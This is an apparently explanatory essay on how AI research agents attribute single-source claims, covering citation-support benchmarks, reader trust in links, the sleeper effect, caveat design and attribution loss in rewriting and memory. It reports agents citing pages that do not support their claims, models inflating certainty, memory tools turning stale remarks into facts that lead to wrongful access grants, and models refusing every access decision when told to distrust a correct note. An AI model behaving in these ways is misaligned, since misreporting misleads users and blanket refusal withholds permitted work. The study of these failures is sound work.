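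A search that never ran is no evidence either way, so the agent should record whether each search finished, failed or never started, and tell the user which. "I searched the university's website and found no mention of the company" gives the user a little evidence. If the agent reports, "The university's purchasing database requires a login, so I could not search it," the user has no new evidence but knows where to look next.

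### What a citation proves

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether the links in agents' reports support the sentences they accompany. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Their software matched each sentence with its link, fetched the page and checked three things:

- whether the link opened;
- whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence;
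- whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

AI judges made the last two checks. A sentence failed the final check if the page contradicted it, the page didn't contain the information, or the judge was unsure.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
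| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
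| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who opens one of these links will usually find a working page on the right subject, and may take that as confirmation without checking for the specific fact. For most of the models, the fact was missing or wrong in at least four cases out of ten.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link, including any that the link was not meant to support. The relevance judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down.

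More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate at which GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. *SafeSearch*, however, found that forcing an agent to search more made it less likely to be misled by a bad page. Both results can hold because reading more pages gives an agent more chances to notice a false one, but also more pages to mix up when it adds citations. Developers who require more searching should also have the agent check each finished sentence against the page it cites.

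An agent could get a perfect score and still report a source's unverified claim as fact. The sentence "The company makes the most accurate cheap sensor", with a link to the company's website, would pass all three checks, as would the accusation against the rival. Onweller and colleagues call the last check "Fact Check", but it compares the sentence only with the cited page and doesn't test whether the page is true. A citation that passes therefore shows only that the source made the claim, which is enough to support the attributed sentence "The company describes its sensor as the most accurate cheap one".

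*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that agents record separately whether a citation is present, whether its source is relevant, whether the source supports or contradicts the claim, and whether the agent omitted other evidence. Omission is easy to overlook because an agent could accurately cite the sensor maker's claim, leave out an independent test that disproved it, and still pass a check of every citation in its report.

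### Do readers open the links?

Readers mostly don't open the sources an AI cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. People who use a research agent may be more careful than people making a quick search, but 1% is very low.

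The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is roughly four in nine of those users, though people may exaggerate how often they check. Chatbot users who did click were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

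Readers often trust a citation without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links that the researchers had taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, so a single link to the sensor maker's website may be enough to make a boast look well supported.

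Participants in that experiment checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Even holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. People who checked trusted the answer less, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

Readers may also trust a familiar name instead of checking the source. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which people scanned an AI system's citations for outlets such as CNN and trusted the answer because they trusted the outlet, often without clicking. Readers don't have the same reason to trust a small company's name, and they can't see from a bare numbered link that the company is the source.

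In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Sources probably help most when they contradict the answer, because the reader can then see the mistake. If a false claim came from the sensor maker's website, citing the website won't reveal the error, because even a careful reader who opens it will find the same claim.

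The agent also can't tell which readers will check a claim. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and recorded which websites they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and not on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. An agent should therefore name the source in the sentence, so that readers who never open a link still see it.

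### Stated doubt and the sleeper effect

Some readers will notice if the agent expresses doubt. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that a language model's expressions of uncertainty can change how far people rely on it. Research on human speakers suggests a modest effect. *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a 2024 experiment in which experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small. For non-experts it was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment did not confirm an earlier theory that speakers are more persuasive when their certainty doesn't match their expertise, as with a hesitant expert.

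An agent's confidence rating may be a poor way to express doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. "Only the company has published this figure" is more useful than "I am 94% confident", because the user can check it.

Even a warning that works at first may not last. In the sleeper effect, people discount a message because they distrust its source, but become more persuaded later, when they no longer connect the message with the source. Hovland and Weiss found an early example of something similar: the source's influence on their students had vanished after four weeks. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether the effect is real. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) report seven failed attempts to produce it,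 with 656 participants in all.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 more experiments. In several, people read a text about an invented product that was attributed either to the magazine *Consumer Reports* or, like the sensor maker's claim, to the manufacturer. Only five of the 29 tests in the series showed a statistically significant sleeper effect, and attempts to replicate the first three of those did not reach significance. The researchers still concluded that the effect is reliable under certain conditions, one of which is that readers learn about the doubtful source *after* reading the message. They proposed that the warning's influence then fades faster than the message's.

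The largest review, Kumkale and Albarracín's *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), supports this narrower conclusion. It combined 72 sets of results. On average, messages from doubtful sources gained 0.08 standard deviations in persuasiveness over time, but the opinions of people who had read no message moved by the same amount. Messages from trusted sources lost about 0.2, so much of the convergence between trusted and distrusted sources comes from trusted ones losing influence. The gain for doubtful sources reached 0.25 when the warning about the source followed the message and readers were motivated and able to think about the message. There was no sleeper effect when the warning came first.

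These experiments mostly tested university students, and none used AI answers, but they suggest an easy precaution. The agent should begin the sentence with "The company describes" instead of naming the source only in a footnote or in caveats at the end. Naming the source first won't make a doubtful claim harmless. In the same review, people who read a message from a doubtful source still agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and 0.30 later. This is another reason to leave out the accusation against the rival.

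### The case against constant caveats

If readers rarely check links and soon forget warnings, an agent might seem to need more caveats. The usual objection is that readers stop noticing caveats when they see too many. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly, which is some evidence that the effect of a single warning fades over time. It doesn't show that readers stop noticing repeated warnings, and none of these experiments gave people a report with a caveat in every line.

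If an agent attaches the same caveat to every claim, the caveat doesn't help the user tell true claims from false ones (its likelihood ratio is 1). Suppose a report contains 40 claims that each rest on one source. Of these, 36 are plain facts with a 95% chance of being true, and four are boasts with a 30% chance. On average, 4.6 of the 40 claims are false, and the user has time to check four. If all 40 carry the caveat, the user has to pick at random and will find about 0.5 false claims on average. If only the boasts carry it, the user can check those and will find 2.8 on average.

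Constant caveats also make the answer longer and can lead users to reject true information. AI systems that read the answer may react even more strongly. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested agents that use a stored note of each person's clearance level to decide whether to grant access to a computer system. When instructed in the prompt not to trust the note, all five models declined to decide any request, even though the note was correct. They decided correctly without the instruction.

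The best reply to the objection is to match the caveat to the claim and to what the user might lose, as with the threshold for stating a claim. One sentence such as "Basic details about the company come from its own website" can cover the address, the product list and the founding year. A claim the company would benefit from making even if it were false needs its own attribution, and one that the user's decision depends on also needs the search note. Too few caveats can be as harmful as too many, for example when chatbots recommended risky shops without a warning.

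An agent can misjudge the stakes, because a user who asks casually about a founding year may later put it in a legal document. So even the plain sentence should link to its source, and the agent should be able to explain where the claim came from if asked.

### How a claim loses its attribution

An agent can attribute a claim correctly in its notes but drop the attribution in its answer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the rewrite gave it as the cause.

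On average across four tasks, the models changed the level of certainty in 30% to 49% of sentences. Two models changed it in about 75% of sentences when rewriting science as news. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

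These figures cover every kind of change in certainty, so they don't show how often "according to the company" disappears. Certainty is also hard to judge, and the people who rated a sample of the sentences agreed only weakly. The direction of the change is still a concern for an agent whose sub-agents condense pages into notes that another model rewrites as a report.

Saving a claim to long-term memory rewrites it again. Kwon tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn an agent's conversations into stored facts. Early in the test conversations, somebody mentioned that a user called Alice was an administrator, which was true at the time. Alice later lost that status, but nobody mentioned the change. Both products stored the old remark as a confident statement, and the agent then granted about 70% of Alice's requests, including every one that needed more access than Alice still had.

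Kwon also gave five models the same false information about Alice in different words:

| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
| The same, attributed to "a user" | 47% to 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% to 40% |
| The same, described as recorded but never verified | 0% to 1% |

Four of the five models treated the attributed note almost the same as the plain one. Naming the source may be enough for a human reader who knows that companies praise their own products, but a note for another AI system should also make clear, in the same sentence as the claim, that nobody has confirmed it. In a related test, a separate "unverified" label had no effect on two of the five models. Kwon used small, artificial scenarios and some old models, but published the code so that others can repeat the tests.

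An attribution can also disappear when someone quotes the agent's answer. Suppose the agent writes, "The university uses the company's sensors. This information comes from the company." A blogger who quotes only the first sentence presents the company's claim as fact. If the agent writes, "The company lists the university as a customer", the blogger would have to rewrite the sentence to remove the source.

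An agent needs exact quotations, like those VeriTrace stores, to restore a lost attribution. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes storing the time with each excerpt. *TRACER* (2026) also labels each sentence in an answer as a quotation, a compression of the evidence or an inference from it. *LMLineage* (2026) describes software that matches each sentence to its likely sources after the agent has written it. These matches are estimates, so it's safer for the agent to save the details when it first reads the page.

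For single-source claims, the record should also include who made the claim, what they could gain from it and how the search for other support went. The entry for the university might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Our customers include" and the university's name |
| Page and time | Address of the customer page, with the date and time of reading |
| Who made the claim | The sensor maker |
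| What it could gain | A more respectable image |
| How the agent's sentence relates to the page | Compression |
| Search of the university's website | Finished, no mention of the company |
| Search of the purchasing database | Failed, login required |
| Wording to keep | "The company lists the university as a customer" |

If the agent later finds a blog post reporting that the university uses the sensors, it can compare the post's date and wording with this record. The post may be quoting the agent's own answer, in which case it isn't a second source.
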